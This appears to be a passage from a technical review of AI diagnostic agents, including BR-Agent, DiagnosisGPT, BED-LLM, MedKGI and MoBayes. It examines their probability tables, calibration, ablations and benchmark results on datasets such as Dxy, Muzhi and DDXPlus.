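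Their own system, DDO, combines a language model with a small reinforcement learning policy. It scored 80.3% on GMD-12 and 94.2% on Dxy, but these figures are not comparable with BR-Agent's because DDO's patient simulator leaks information about the diagnosis to the agent. When a case doesn't mention a symptom, the simulator looks up the true disease and answers according to how common the symptom is in that disease. In one example, the record did not mention fever, and the simulator answered yes because about half of pneumonia patients have one.

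BR-Agent's symptom recall on Muzhi is five times that of KR-DS, yet its accuracy is only 3 points higher. The reason may be that Muzhi's other recorded symptoms add little to the opening ones. When a baseline classifier in *NeuralSympCheck* received every symptom instead of only the opening ones, its accuracy rose from 61.3% to 65.8% on Muzhi and from 66.4% to 77.3% on Dxy. The 2018 classifier gained more on Muzhi, reaching 71%, but BR-Agent is already above that. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that Muzhi's diseases are hard to tell apart, which seems less likely. Their example, bronchitis and infantile diarrhea, is an odd choice because one affects the lungs and the other the gut.

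The recall figures are also hard to compare because Liu and colleagues don't report how many questions each system asked. An agent that asks twenty questions will usually find more symptoms than one that asks three, even if its questions are no better.

### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removes part of a system to see how much that part contributes. This table again gives accuracy, with recall in brackets.

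| Version | Dxy | Muzhi | GMD-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BR-Agent | 84.6% (48.6%) | 76% (67%) | 82% (50%) |
| No separating matrix | 83.7% (38.2%) | 75% (70%) | 81% (44%) |
| No confirming matrix | 81.7% (43.7%) | 74% (57%) | 80% (43%) |
| Neural network in place of both matrices | 76.0% (28.4%) | 73% (29%) | 74% (17%) |
| Neural network in place of everything | 72.1% (16.1%) | 67% (6%) | 65% (22%) |

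Liu and colleagues label the last version "w/o BayesNet", but it also lacks the matrices and uses a plain three-layer network to pick every action. The full drop of 17 points on GMD-12 therefore overstates the Bayesian network's contribution. The difference between the last two rows is a better estimate, at 4 points on Dxy, 6 on Muzhi and 9 on GMD-12 (about 4, 9 and 22 patients).

Even this comparison may overstate the Bayesian network's contribution, because the plain neural network is a weak baseline. A2C-GCN is also fully neural, and it scored 72% on GMD-12 against the plain network's 65%. BR-Agent without its matrices scored 74%, only 2 points above A2C-GCN. Most of BR-Agent's lead over A2C-GCN on Dxy and GMD-12 appears only when the matrices choose the questions. But the matrices depend on disease probabilities, so the contributions of the two parts can't be fully separated.

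With one matrix removed, BR-Agent correctly diagnoses between one and three fewer patients on Dxy and Muzhi, and between two and five fewer on GMD-12. With only one matrix left, μ has nothing to balance, so the neural network no longer affects which question ranks first. A designer could therefore remove the least explicable part of BR-Agent with very little loss of accuracy, and an auditor could then fully trace the choice of question. The best argument for keeping it is that symptom recall falls by 10 points on Dxy without the separating matrix. Liu and colleagues did not test a fixed μ, which might keep both matrices and most of the benefit.

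They also did not test a version that keeps its probability tables fixed during reward training. The nearest comparison is Guan and Baral's network, which uses counts alone and gets about 4 fewer patients right on Dxy and 15 fewer on Muzhi. But it differs from BR-Agent in other ways. For example, it can rule out a disease because of a symptom that never occurs with that disease in the training cases. In BR-Agent, such a pair has no arrow, so the probability comes from an entry that starts at 0.5, and the disease stays possible. This could account for part of the gap on Muzhi.

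### Ratings by two clinicians

Two clinicians rated BR-Agent's decisions from 1 to 5. They judged whether each question made sense given the agent's disease probabilities and had a reasonable purpose (confirming or separating). They also judged whether the known symptoms justified each diagnosis.

| System | Questions | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent-A2C | 2.35 | 2.78 |
| Retrieval | 2.52 | 1.22 |
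| BR-Agent | 4.30 | 4.39 |

The clinicians agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.78 for BR-Agent's questions and 0.75 for its diagnoses. BR-Agent's scores are high in absolute terms, so they are informative even without the comparison.

The comparison is weak because Liu and colleagues built both of the other systems, explaining that existing ones were not transparent enough to rate. The first is a modified A2C-GCN. The second justifies each action by finding the most similar case in the dataset, and its score of 1.22 for diagnoses suggests that it was not a serious competitor.

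Clinicians could also rate a question highly when the disease probabilities behind it were wrong, because they took those probabilities as given. The question's stated purpose is even less certain, since it comes from μ. The symptom frequencies Jia and colleagues report for Dxy's pneumonia cases add to the earlier doubt about whether BR-Agent asked about rales to confirm pneumonia. Cough occurs in 88% of these cases, phlegm in 65%, fever in 53% and moist lung rales in only 17%. If the case came from Dxy, the confirming matrix would have ranked rales well below the other three. Unless the agent already had answers about the more common symptoms, the separating matrix probably determined the choice of question despite its smaller weight. A clinician could find the label "confirming" reasonable for a question about rales even if it was the wrong explanation.

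### Why so many entries stayed near 0.5

Liu and colleagues found that many of the Bayesian network's probabilities were still near 0.5 after training, and they suggest that the datasets are too small to adjust them all. The layout of the tables made this likely because, as described earlier, counting fills only k of the 2ᵏ entries for a symptom with k linked diseases. That is half the table when k is 1 or 2, and less when k is larger.

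The totals can be estimated from Guan and Baral's figures for the training sets. They count a link wherever a disease and a symptom occur together, which gives an average of 3.1 diseases per symptom for Dxy and 3.4 for Muzhi. The entries below are the minimum for that many links.

| | Dxy | Muzhi |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 41 | 66 |
| Links | 128 | 224 |
| Entries in the symptom tables | 368 | 736 |
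| Entries filled by counting | 128 | 224 |
| Entries starting at 0.5 | 240 (65%) | 512 (70%) |

BR-Agent requires more shared cases before it draws an arrow, so its tables are probably smaller. But at any threshold, at least half the entries start as guesses. On GMD-12, which has 12 diseases, the share can be much higher. If a typical symptom there had six linked diseases, counting would fill 6 of the 64 entries in its table, and the 118 tables together would have 7,552 entries, about four for every training case.

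Whether the guessed entries matter depends on how much probability the network gives to the disease combinations they cover. Take five diseases, each with a prior of 0.2. BR-Agent's network treats them as independent, so before any answers it assigns a probability of 33% to the patient having none of them, 41% to exactly one and 26% to two or more. The network therefore starts with 59% of its probability on combinations that never occur in the data. For a symptom linked to all five diseases, every entry for those combinations is a guess.

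Now suppose a patient says yes to three such symptoms, each of which occurs in 80% of pneumonia cases and 10% of cases of every other disease. This is strong evidence for pneumonia. The result depends on how the designer fills the tables:

| Method | Numbers needed per symptom | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| BR-Agent's starting values | 32 | 0.489 |
| Noisy-OR with a leak of 0.001 | 6 | 0.985 |
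| One disease per patient | 5 | 0.992 |

With BR-Agent's starting values, the network gives a 35% chance that the patient has none of the five diseases. The guessed entries make three symptoms quite likely in someone with no disease. Saley and colleagues avoid this in ProbMedTOD by using the noisy-OR rule and assuming one active disease.

Training evidently corrects some of the entries, because BR-Agent reached posteriors of 0.96 and 0.97 in the published examples. Other entries can stay at 0.5 without doing harm. The chance that a patient has all five diseases is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so the entry for that combination barely affects any result and receives almost no training signal. Errors matter more in the entries for no linked disease and for pairs of diseases. Liu and colleagues don't specify which entries stayed near 0.5, so an auditor should check those two groups first.

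Unlike noisy-OR, a full table could record, for example, that two diseases together cause a symptom much more often than independent causes would. Learning this would take data on patients with several diseases, and He and colleagues could not find a dataset of such patients for testing symptom checkers. BR-Agent currently lacks the data to fill the extra entries in its tables.

An entry of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since it may be an initial guess that training never changed, the actual proportion of patients in the data, or a value that training happened to reach. Storing the starting value and the number of patients behind each entry would distinguish these cases with little extra effort. The readable tables at least made the problem visible, whereas a weight of 0.5 in a deep Q-network would not look suspicious.

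### A matrix with a misleading name

The entries in the confirming matrix are not true conditional probabilities, because the calculation divides by the number of symptom reports instead of the number of patients. If 100 patients with a disease report 200 symptoms in total, and 90 of the patients report a cough, the entry for cough is 90 ÷ 200 = 0.45 instead of 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90.

The real entries would be further off. The frequencies that Jia and colleagues give for pneumonia in Dxy add up to more than 4.7, so cough would get an entry below 0.19 even though 88% of the patients have it.

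The division shrinks all of a disease's entries equally, so the agent can still compare symptoms within that disease. It also puts the two matrices on the same scale, so that μ can mix them. However, it distorts comparisons between diseases. If cough occurs in 90% of patients with each of two diseases, but patients report two symptoms on average with the first and three with the second, the entries for cough are 0.45 and 0.30. The agent then gives cough less weight when it suspects the second disease, only because patients with that disease report more symptoms. An audit trail could show the true share of patients beside each entry without changing how the agent works.

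### What reward training does to the tables

Reward training can move an entry away from the observed frequency. The pneumonia case suggests that this can improve the table, though it could also make it wrong. Rales occur in 17% of Dxy's pneumonia cases, so BR-Agent's entry for a patient with only pneumonia would start near 0.17, while the entry for a patient with no linked disease starts at 0.5. At those values, a "yes" to rales shifts the odds from pneumonia toward no disease, which is medically absurd.

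By the earlier calculation, rales were about 34 times as likely with pneumonia as without it after training. If the case came from Dxy and the pneumonia entry stayed at 0.17, the average probability of rales without pneumonia was about 0.005. Training must then have lowered the guessed entries a lot, unless earlier answers had already ruled out the combinations with those entries. Lowering them would make the table more medically accurate, because rales are rare in colds and diarrhea.

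Training could also correct the bias that comes from counting unasked symptoms as absent. Suppose doctors asked only 50 of 100 pneumonia patients about phlegm, and 40 said yes. Counting gives a table entry of 0.40, but the usual simulator replies "not sure" for the other 50 patients, so 80% of its definite answers are "yes". An entry of 0.80 would lead to better diagnoses, so training might well raise the 0.40 toward that value.

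An entry can also rise because it makes the agent more likely to ask a question that earns reward, and the finished table looks the same either way. An auditor would have to compare each entry with its starting value. Dxy has 423 training cases, or about 85 per disease, so a counted frequency of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.10. A change to 0.75 during training would be within that margin, but a doctor should review a change to 0.95. Liu and colleagues released their code and GMD-12, so other researchers can make this comparison.

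A fair test of reward training would also need a better untrained version for comparison, such as a frozen noisy-OR network built from the same counts. Freezing BR-Agent's own starting tables would leave all the 0.5 guesses in place, and training would look valuable just for removing them. Comparing against the noisy-OR network would show whether reward training adds anything beyond removing those guesses.

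### Confidence without a calibration test

Liu and colleagues report how often BR-Agent is right, but not whether its stated probabilities match its accuracy. The diagnosis report in the pneumonia case gives a confidence of 97%, but the tests don't show whether diagnoses at this level are right 97% of the time.

BR-Agent always ends with a diagnosis, so if it were well calibrated, its average confidence on Muzhi would be close to its accuracy of 76%. If it made half of its diagnoses at 0.97 confidence, the other half would have to average 0.55. An average that low is possible because the agent also makes a diagnosis when it runs out of turns. If most consultations end near 0.97 instead, BR-Agent is badly overconfident on Muzhi.

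Checking whether the probabilities are accurate requires only the final probability from each test consultation. Out of 100 diagnoses made at 0.97, about three should be wrong, and ten errors would be unlikely to be chance. Separating the diagnoses made when the agent crossed its threshold from those made when it ran out of turns would also show whether it should abstain in the second group.

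## Language models that state their own probabilities: Chain of Diagnosis, BED-LLM and MedKGI

BR-Agent was tested on at most 12 diseases, and even for those there was too little data to fill its probability tables. Language models were trained on text about thousands of diseases, so several research groups now get some or all of the probabilities from them.

*CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to write down its confidence in each disease. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) prompts a language model for possible hypotheses and the likely answers under each, then calculates information gain outside the model. *MedKGI* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) takes the links between diseases and symptoms from a knowledge graph, a large database of such links.

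| | Chain of Diagnosis | BED-LLM | MedKGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | retrieval program | language model | language model |
| Prior | none | equal for all candidates | text similarity |
| Probability of an answer given a candidate | none | language model | 1 ÷ number of linked symptoms |
| Current probabilities | language model | equal for all candidates not ruled out | Bayes' rule |
| Next question | language model | highest expected information gain | language model, from the symptoms with the highest gain |

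### Chain of Diagnosis

Chen and colleagues used this method to train DiagnosisGPT, which covers 9,604 diseases. At each turn, the model lists the patient's symptoms, and a retrieval program finds the diseases that match them best (three in the published examples). The model then writes a paragraph comparing these diseases and gives each a confidence, with the confidences adding up to 1. If the highest confidence exceeds a threshold, the model names that disease. Otherwise it asks a question.

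DiagnosisGPT learned to write these confidences by imitating GPT-4, which invented five patients per disease from encyclopedia entries and then wrote the reasoning and confidences for each. Two doctors checked 100 of the invented cases and found only six that might be wrong. The confidences are less trustworthy than the cases because they aren't based on patient counts. Whenever GPT-4 gave a wrong disease a confidence at or above the threshold, the program reported the error to GPT-4 and made it try again. The training examples therefore never give a wrong disease a confidence that high, so they cannot teach the model calibration.

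Entropy guides the choice of question only in DiagnosisGPT's training data. For each example, the program compared the patient's unreported symptoms, plus one that GPT-4 suggested, and chose the symptom that would most reduce the entropy of the confidences when added to the case. Expected information gain would also have included the effect of a "no" answer. In use, DiagnosisGPT writes a question without this calculation, so an auditor has no calculation to repeat. Someone with a copy of the model could regenerate its confidences but could not derive them from anything simpler than the model itself.

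One published consultation shows the problem. A patient reports an abdominal lump and severe pain, and later confirms blood in the stool.

| Disease | Confidence before the answer | Confidence after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intestinal tumor | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Recurrent retroperitoneal tumor | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Greater omental cyst | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

The model's first explanation already cites rectal bleeding, which the patient has not yet mentioned. It also calls an intestinal tumor the most likely diagnosis, although the retroperitoneal tumor has the highest confidence. The explanation after the patient's answer is identical, although the confidences have changed. Unless Chen and colleagues printed one explanation twice by mistake, it cannot account for both sets of confidences.

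If the confidences were posteriors, as Chen and colleagues suggest, each of these ratios would be proportional to the probability of bloody stools given that disease. Bloody stools would then be 1.8 times as likely with the cyst as with the retroperitoneal tumor. In the written explanation, however, cysts have the weaker association with rectal bleeding. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) scores this kind of consistency by correlating the changes in a model's odds with the changes that its own conditional probabilities imply.

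In another consultation, the list of candidate diseases changes. For a patient with an inflamed lump and a fever, the model gives a confidence of 0.4 to suppurative mastitis (a breast infection), 0.3 to geotrichosis (a fungal infection) and 0.3 to granulomatous lymphadenitis. The patient then mentions a mild headache. The retrieval program replaces mastitis and geotrichosis with two scalp conditions, and the confidence in lymphadenitis doubles to 0.6, enough for a diagnosis. The two dropped diseases had held 70% of the confidence, and there was no evidence against them. *MedClarify* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to a language model's scores because adding a new fact to the case description does not guarantee that the confidences will follow the evidence.

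Asking questions made DiagnosisGPT more accurate. With a threshold of 0.6 and at most five questions, its accuracy rose from 60.5% to 75.4% on Dxy and from 62.0% to 65.5% on Muzhi. Chen and colleagues also built DxBench, a set of 1,148 real online consultations covering 461 diseases, on which accuracy rose from 56.9% to 64.5%. The model had to choose among only three diseases on DxBench, and accuracy fell to 44.2% when the retrieval program had to find the candidates among all 9,604. In a separate check on invented patients, the retrieval program's first three candidates included the right disease 73.6% of the time. In the other cases, an agent that considers only three candidates cannot give the right disease any confidence.

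The stated confidences also help the agent decide when to stop asking questions. A version that decided this without them asked an average of 0.8 questions per case on DxBench instead of 1.8, and its accuracy was 59.2% instead of 62.4%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the confidences are reliable because more than 90% of diagnoses above a threshold of 0.55 were correct on all three datasets. Accuracy above a threshold doesn't show whether the confidences are calibrated. If those diagnoses had an average confidence of 0.65, for example, 90% accuracy would mean the model was underconfident by 25 points. The figure also leaves out every case below the threshold. The model received all the recorded symptoms at once, so the result shows little about its confidence partway through a consultation.

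The model's confidences seem to respond weakly to answers. On DxBench, their average entropy fell from 1.467 bits in the first round to 1.380 in the third and 1.369 in the fifth. Three equally likely diseases have an entropy of 1.585 bits, so the model remained very uncertain. The total fall of 0.10 bits is less than a third of the gain expected from the single question about lung rales in the worked example. The true effect may be larger if the later averages leave out consultations that had already ended. The small fall is consistent with earlier work, cited in *BayesPath* (2026), which found that language models depart from Bayesian posteriors and stop updating too early.

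### BED-LLM

BED-LLM applies Bayesian experimental design, the theory of choosing observations for the information they should provide, to a language model. Choudhury and colleagues tested it on games of 20 Questions and on film preferences, not on diagnosis, though they list diagnosis as a possible use. At each turn of 20 Questions, the program does the following:

1. It asks the language model for a varied list of at least 15 hypotheses that fit the answers so far.
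2. It rejects any hypothesis under which the model gives an answer already received a probability below 0.2.
3. It gives the remaining hypotheses equal probability.
4. It asks the model for 15 possible questions, calculates the expected information gain of each, and asks the best one.

The formula for the gain uses the entropy of the answer, H:

expected gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, if the hypothesis is known)

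As in BSODA's formula, the second term subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the hypothesis were known. For example, whether a patient reports tiredness may be hard to predict whichever disease they have. For lung rales in the worked example, weighting the diseases by their posteriors gives 0.797 − 0.459 = 0.338 bits, the same as in the earlier calculation.

The answer probabilities are the probabilities the language model computes for possible next words, such as "yes" or "no". If the program logs these probabilities and the hypotheses, an auditor can recompute the choice of question exactly. With a downloadable model, the auditor could also reproduce the answer probabilities. But if the model gives lung rales a probability of 0.7 in pneumonia, the auditor can't trace that number to a patient count or textbook entry.

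Explicit calculation helped a great deal. The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the right answer in 20 Questions, with 100 targets in each category.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply asked to play | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Model picks the best of the candidate questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| No rejection of inconsistent hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Model supplies P(hypothesis given answer) instead | 70% | 55% | 26% |
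| Full BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The results also show why a language model's stated beliefs need checking. After learning that the target was male, GPT-4o-mini still proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. In another test, 200 separate guesses clustered on a few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh, although many others fitted the answers. Choudhury and colleagues also point out that a language model's probabilities generally break the rule that P(hypothesis) × P(answer given hypothesis) must equal P(answer) × P(hypothesis given answer). The fourth row of the table shows that the model was more useful when it estimated the answer from the hypothesis rather than the hypothesis from the answer. In medicine, this means estimating the symptom from the disease.

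The rejection rule suits 20 Questions, where most answers are clearly true or false of each target, but it would suit diagnosis badly. Suppose the language model's answer probabilities matched those in the worked example, and the patient said yes to cough and then to lung rales.

| | Respiratory infection | Pneumonia | Hand-foot-and-mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| After cough, Bayes' rule | 0.689 | 0.295 | 0.016 |
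| After cough, BED-LLM | 0.5 | 0.5 | rejected |
| After rales, Bayes' rule | 0.143 | 0.857 | 0.001 |
| After rales, BED-LLM | rejected | 1 | rejected |

BED-LLM would rule out a respiratory infection where Bayes' rule leaves a one-in-seven chance of one. It also gives all remaining hypotheses equal probability, which ignores how common each disease is. A medical version could keep the answer probabilities and combine them with real priors by Bayes' rule. Choudhury and colleagues avoid full Bayesian updating because it needs too many calls to the language model when the hypotheses are open-ended, but a short list of diseases would require far fewer.

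### MedKGI

In MedKGI, a language model proposes candidate diseases, and a program finds them in PrimeKG, a public medical knowledge graph. The program calculates disease probabilities by Bayes' rule and ranks symptoms by expected information gain. The language model then turns the top-ranked symptoms into a question.

MedKGI's disease probabilities are easier to recompute than those of the other two systems, but they are hard to interpret. To recompute them, an auditor needs only the logged candidates and symptoms, PrimeKG, and PubMedBERT, a public language model for biomedical text.

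Each disease's prior is the average similarity between PubMedBERT's representations of its name and of the patient's confirmed symptoms. This measures how related the words are, not how common the disease is. "Fever" may well be closer to "Lassa fever" than to "influenza", though influenza is far more common. The confirmed symptoms are then used again as evidence in Bayes' rule, so the calculation counts them twice, as the Baidu system did.

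The probability of a symptom given a disease is 1 divided by the number of symptoms linked to that disease. If pneumonia has 20 linked symptoms, each gets a probability of 0.05, however common the symptom is in pneumonia. If hand-foot-and-mouth disease has four, each gets 0.25. A "yes" to fever then counts five times as strongly for hand-foot-and-mouth disease as for pneumonia, only because the graph lists fewer symptoms for it. A "no" to fever multiplies the probability of pneumonia by 0.95 before rescaling, whereas the worked example's table would multiply it by 0.2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that treating all symptoms as equally likely can lead to poor questions.

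The graph also has few links between diseases and symptoms. Wang and colleagues count 11,072 links for 17,080 diseases, so at least 6,000 diseases have no linked symptoms. QMR-DT had more than three times as many links for far fewer diseases.

MedKGI stops after 20 questions or when the list of candidates stays the same for several turns, and the language model then names the disease. The probabilities do not decide this diagnosis, so an auditor could recompute every posterior without learning why the agent chose its final answer.

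MedKGI still did well on cases adapted from medical exams. With the small language model Qwen3-8B, it was right in 69.8% of the English cases, against 61.3% for the next best systems, and it needed the fewest turns. The published percentages fit a test set of 106 cases, so the lead of 8.5 points is about nine cases, and its margin of error is roughly 13 points. With Llama 3.1, another small model, the lead was one case.

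Choosing symptoms at random instead of by information gain cut accuracy to 31.1%. Even crude probabilities can evidently produce useful questions, probably because information gain depends heavily on which candidates are linked to the symptom. Removing the knowledge graph cut accuracy by 25 points to 44.3%, but this drop probably overstates the graph's contribution, because AgentClinic, a simpler system using the same language model without a graph, scored 59.4%. Wang and colleagues did not test calibration.

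### Calibration and the reasons behind decisions

The best evidence on stated confidence during a consultation comes from Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*. They gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 between 1% and 100% of the information in each of 583 cases and compared 27 ways of measuring confidence. When GPT-4.1 stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the average correlated with its accuracy at 0.98 or higher on all three datasets.

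The correlation is encouraging but doesn't establish calibration. Confidence and accuracy could also correlate perfectly if confidence rose from 90% to 95% while accuracy rose from 30% to 60%. The correlation also compares averages at six levels of information, not individual patients. On cases from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, stated confidence poorly distinguished right diagnoses from wrong ones.

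Confidence calculated from a model's internal probabilities can be misleadingly high when the output is a disease name made up of several tokens. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it produces as five tokens. It gave the first token, "Ant", a very low probability, but the remaining tokens were almost certain once "Ant" was written. Averaging over all five gave the wrong diagnosis a confidence of 0.754. BED-LLM largely avoids this problem by using the probabilities of short answers instead of long names.

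A language model's decision may not be based on the probability it states, even when that probability is calibrated. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 60% probability of disease but chooses to treat only half of them. If the disease is more common in the treated half, the model used information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found such gaps across four medical settings, though they were small for the strongest models. This supports treating a strong model's stated probability as a fair summary of its judgment, but the study did not test how models choose their questions.

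### The case for using a language model's numbers

The strongest argument for these systems is that they can consider more diseases. DiagnosisGPT covers about 16 times as many diseases as the QMR knowledge base, without the years of expert work that QMR took to build. BED-LLM doesn't need a fixed list of diseases. A Bayesian network cannot suggest a disease that its designers left out, so for a patient with a rare disease, a rough confidence in the right diagnosis is more useful than an exact posterior over a list that omits it.

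The explanations can help a doctor even when they don't show how the model reached its answer. DiagnosisGPT lists typical symptoms for each candidate from its disease database, and a doctor can compare these with the patient's symptoms. Chen and colleagues also found that the reasoning in their training data covered all the symptoms and candidates more often than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did. This makes a reader less likely to overlook a candidate, but a complete explanation can still be unfaithful, as the consultation about the abdominal lump suggests.

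Avoiding a probability table saves work at the start but makes errors harder to correct. If a doctor disputes the probability of lung rales in respiratory infections, a developer could overwrite the number in BED-LLM and recalculate which question to ask. In MedKGI, the developer would first have to replace the rule that makes all of a disease's symptoms equally likely. DiagnosisGPT has no such number to change, so the developer would have to retrain the model and then check whether its confidences changed as intended.

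## MoBayes: the language model handles only the wording

DiagnosisGPT, BED-LLM and MedKGI all leave part of the diagnosis to a language model. MoBayes gives all of it to a Bayesian network, and the language model only reads the patient's answers and phrases the questions. Kesmen and colleagues, a team led from the Swiss technical university EPFL, released MoBayes in April 2026. They call its design "strict separation" and argue that it makes diagnosis more accurate as well as easier to audit. MoBayes did very well on simulated patients, but most of its lead over other systems seems to come from its probability tables.

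### How a consultation runs

For DDXPlus, Kesmen and colleagues filled the tables by counting findings in about 1.03 million training records. They split most multiple-choice items, such as the type of pain, into separate yes-or-no findings, which gave 314 findings for the 49 diseases. Like Guan and Baral's system, MoBayes uses a naive Bayes structure, which assumes that each patient has one disease and that findings are independent once the disease is fixed.

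These tables contain no zeros, unlike Guan and Baral's. For each disease, the program converts the counts for a finding into percentages, then adds 1 to both the "yes" and "no" percentages. A finding in 70% of patients gets a probability of 71 ÷ 102 = 0.696, and one that never occurs gets 1 ÷ 102, or about 0.01. An unexpected symptom therefore can't rule a disease out. But a finding in one patient per thousand gets a probability of 0.011, about eleven times too high. Adding 1 to the raw counts would have avoided this, since the data averages about 21,000 records per disease.

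A consultation works like this:

1. The language model turns the opening message into triples of feature, value and confidence, such as (fever, yes, likely), and the network updates the disease probabilities.
2. The program picks the finding with the highest expected information gain among those it hasn't asked about.
3. The language model phrases the question. It receives the name of the finding, the allowed answers, and a note that the system's confidence is low, medium or high, which is meant to affect only its tone.
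4. The patient replies. Simple text patterns handle clear answers such as "yes", and the language model handles the rest. If the reply is unclear, the agent asks again.
5. The network updates the probabilities. After at least 12 questions, the program names the leading disease once its posterior reaches a threshold. If no disease gets there before the question limit, the program abstains.

The language model never receives the disease probabilities. It can influence the diagnosis only through how it words questions and interprets answers, but both matter a lot.

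### Soft evidence

Patients often hedge, and "I think so" should count for less than "yes". MoBayes handles this with soft evidence, a way of updating on an uncertain observation. The language model attaches one of five labels to its reading, and each label has a fixed weight, c. For each disease, the program then replaces the usual conditional probability with:

c × P(value | disease) + (1 − c)

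At c = 1 this is the ordinary Bayesian update. As c approaches 0, the result approaches 1 for every disease, and the answer has no effect.

After the cough, the posteriors in the worked example are 0.689 for a respiratory infection, 0.295 for pneumonia and 0.016 for hand-foot-and-mouth disease. The patient answers "I think so" about lung rales, so c is 0.5. The factors for the three diseases, in the same order, are 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.525, 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 = 0.850 and 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.505. Multiplying each posterior by its factor and rescaling gives pneumonia a probability of 0.404. The next table shows the result for each label.

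| Label | c | Kind of answer | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 1.00 | "yes", "definitely" | 0.857 |
| Likely | 0.80 | needs some interpretation | 0.571 |
| Uncertain | 0.50 | "I think so", "maybe" | 0.404 |
| Unlikely | 0.25 | only partly related | 0.337 |
| Very unlikely | 0.05 | contradictory | 0.302 |

Kesmen and colleagues use labels because they consider language models better at ranking certainty than at putting a number on it. The number assigned to each label still affects how much a reading counts. Under the formula, in effect, a patient with the finding always produces this reading, while a patient without it produces the reading with probability 1 − c. A "maybe" is therefore treated as twice as likely from a patient who has rales as from one who doesn't. A firm "yes" is treated as impossible from a patient without rales, so the formula doesn't allow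 for a patient's mistake or a misreading. A developer could check these weights by counting how often each label comes with a wrong reading.

### A pneumothorax consultation

In one published consultation, the patient has a spontaneous pneumothorax, a lung that has collapsed without an injury. The patient reports pleuritic pain (typically sharper on breathing in) in the upper chest, even at rest.

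The agent first asks about spreading pain, chronic lung disease, the color of any rash, pain in the upper abdomen, recent surgery and palpitations. The patient denies all of them, then says yes to smoking. The patient answers no to the next six questions, about being overweight, fatigue, heavy drinking, past smoking, tugging pain and exhausting pain, but says yes to question 14, about a previous spontaneous pneumothorax. The patient also says yes to "heartbreaking" pain, and MoBayes diagnoses a pneumothorax with a probability of 0.999.

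A doctor might have asked about a previous pneumothorax much sooner. Choosing questions by information gain probably delayed this one because a "yes" was unlikely while the disease was unlikely. Suppose half of pneumothorax patients have had one before, compared with 1% of other patients. If we treat all other diseases as one group, the question provides an expected 0.09 bits when pneumothorax has a probability of 0.05, but 0.29 bits when it has a probability of 0.40.

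Kesmen and colleagues tried a second score that measures information gain among only the three leading diseases. The program adds this score once one disease reaches a probability of 0.3. At its best setting, it raised accuracy from 76% to 88%, a gain of six patients out of 50. However, they tried five settings on the same patients, and one lowered accuracy to 72%.

The consultation also shows a drawback of the independence assumption. After the patient said they currently smoked, the agent asked whether they were a former smoker. The first answer had already answered this question, but the network treats the two findings as separate evidence and counts both.

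MoBayes also ignores anything the patient volunteers beyond an answer to the question, a limitation that Kesmen and colleagues acknowledge. When the agent asked about tugging pain, the patient said it was more of a "knife-stroke, heartbreaking pain". The agent recorded only the "no" to tugging and three questions later asked whether the pain was heartbreaking.

That last question shows how wording can alter a finding. "Heartbreaking" is one of the DDXPlus pain types and is probably a poor translation of a word for tearing pain. The language model's wording, "heartbreaking or emotionally overwhelming", turned it into a question about emotion. An audit trail should include the question as the patient saw it, because this change would not be visible from the coded finding alone.

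The 0.999 also needs context, because the commercial program behind DDXPlus was far less certain about a similar patient. Fansi Tchango and colleagues describe a 79-year-old woman in the dataset with a pneumothorax. The program ranked pneumothorax seventh, with a probability of only 0.06, and unstable angina first. A doctor who reviewed the case called for thorough questions about the heart, even though the patient would have answered "no" to them. Across DDXPlus, the program ranked the simulated disease first for just over 70% of patients. A high score on DDXPlus therefore means recovering the disease that the simulator drew, which may not be the one a careful doctor would rank first.

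### Accuracy in the tests

Kesmen and colleagues ran two tests on DDXPlus patients. One used a patient simulator based on PatientSim, and the other used the simulator from MEDDxAgent, a system of several cooperating language-model agents. A third test, AgentClinic-MedQA, uses cases adapted from US medical licensing questions. The table shows how often each system ranked the right disease first across 100 patients, with 95% intervals in brackets.

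| System | DDXPlus, PatientSim | DDXPlus, MEDDxAgent simulator | AgentClinic-MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoBayes | 82% (74–89) | 81% (73–88) | 70% (61–79) |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 52% (42–62) | 41% (31–51) | 71% (62–80) |
| Prompt to update probabilities | 60% (51–69) | 41% (31–51) | 63% (53–73) |
| MEDDxAgent | 45% (35–55) | 56% (46–66) | 71% (62–80) |
| MEDDxAgent without literature search | 41% (31–51) | 39% (30–49) | 80% (72–88) |
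| DiagnosisGPT | 11% (5–18) | 4% (1–8) | 46% (36–56) |

All of these systems except DiagnosisGPT used the same small language model, GPT-5.4-nano. MoBayes has a large lead on both DDXPlus tests, but not on AgentClinic-MedQA. DiagnosisGPT scored low partly because it had to find its candidates among thousands of diseases.

Kesmen and colleagues also compared MoBayes with larger models that ran the whole consultation by themselves. This comparison used 50 patients per test.

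| System | DDXPlus, PatientSim | DDXPlus, MEDDxAgent simulator | AgentClinic-MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano | 78% (66–90) | 80% (68–90) | 76% (64–88) |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 60% (46–72) | 58% (44–72) | 60% (46–74) |
| MoBayes with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74% (62–86) | 84% (74–94) | 78% (66–88) |
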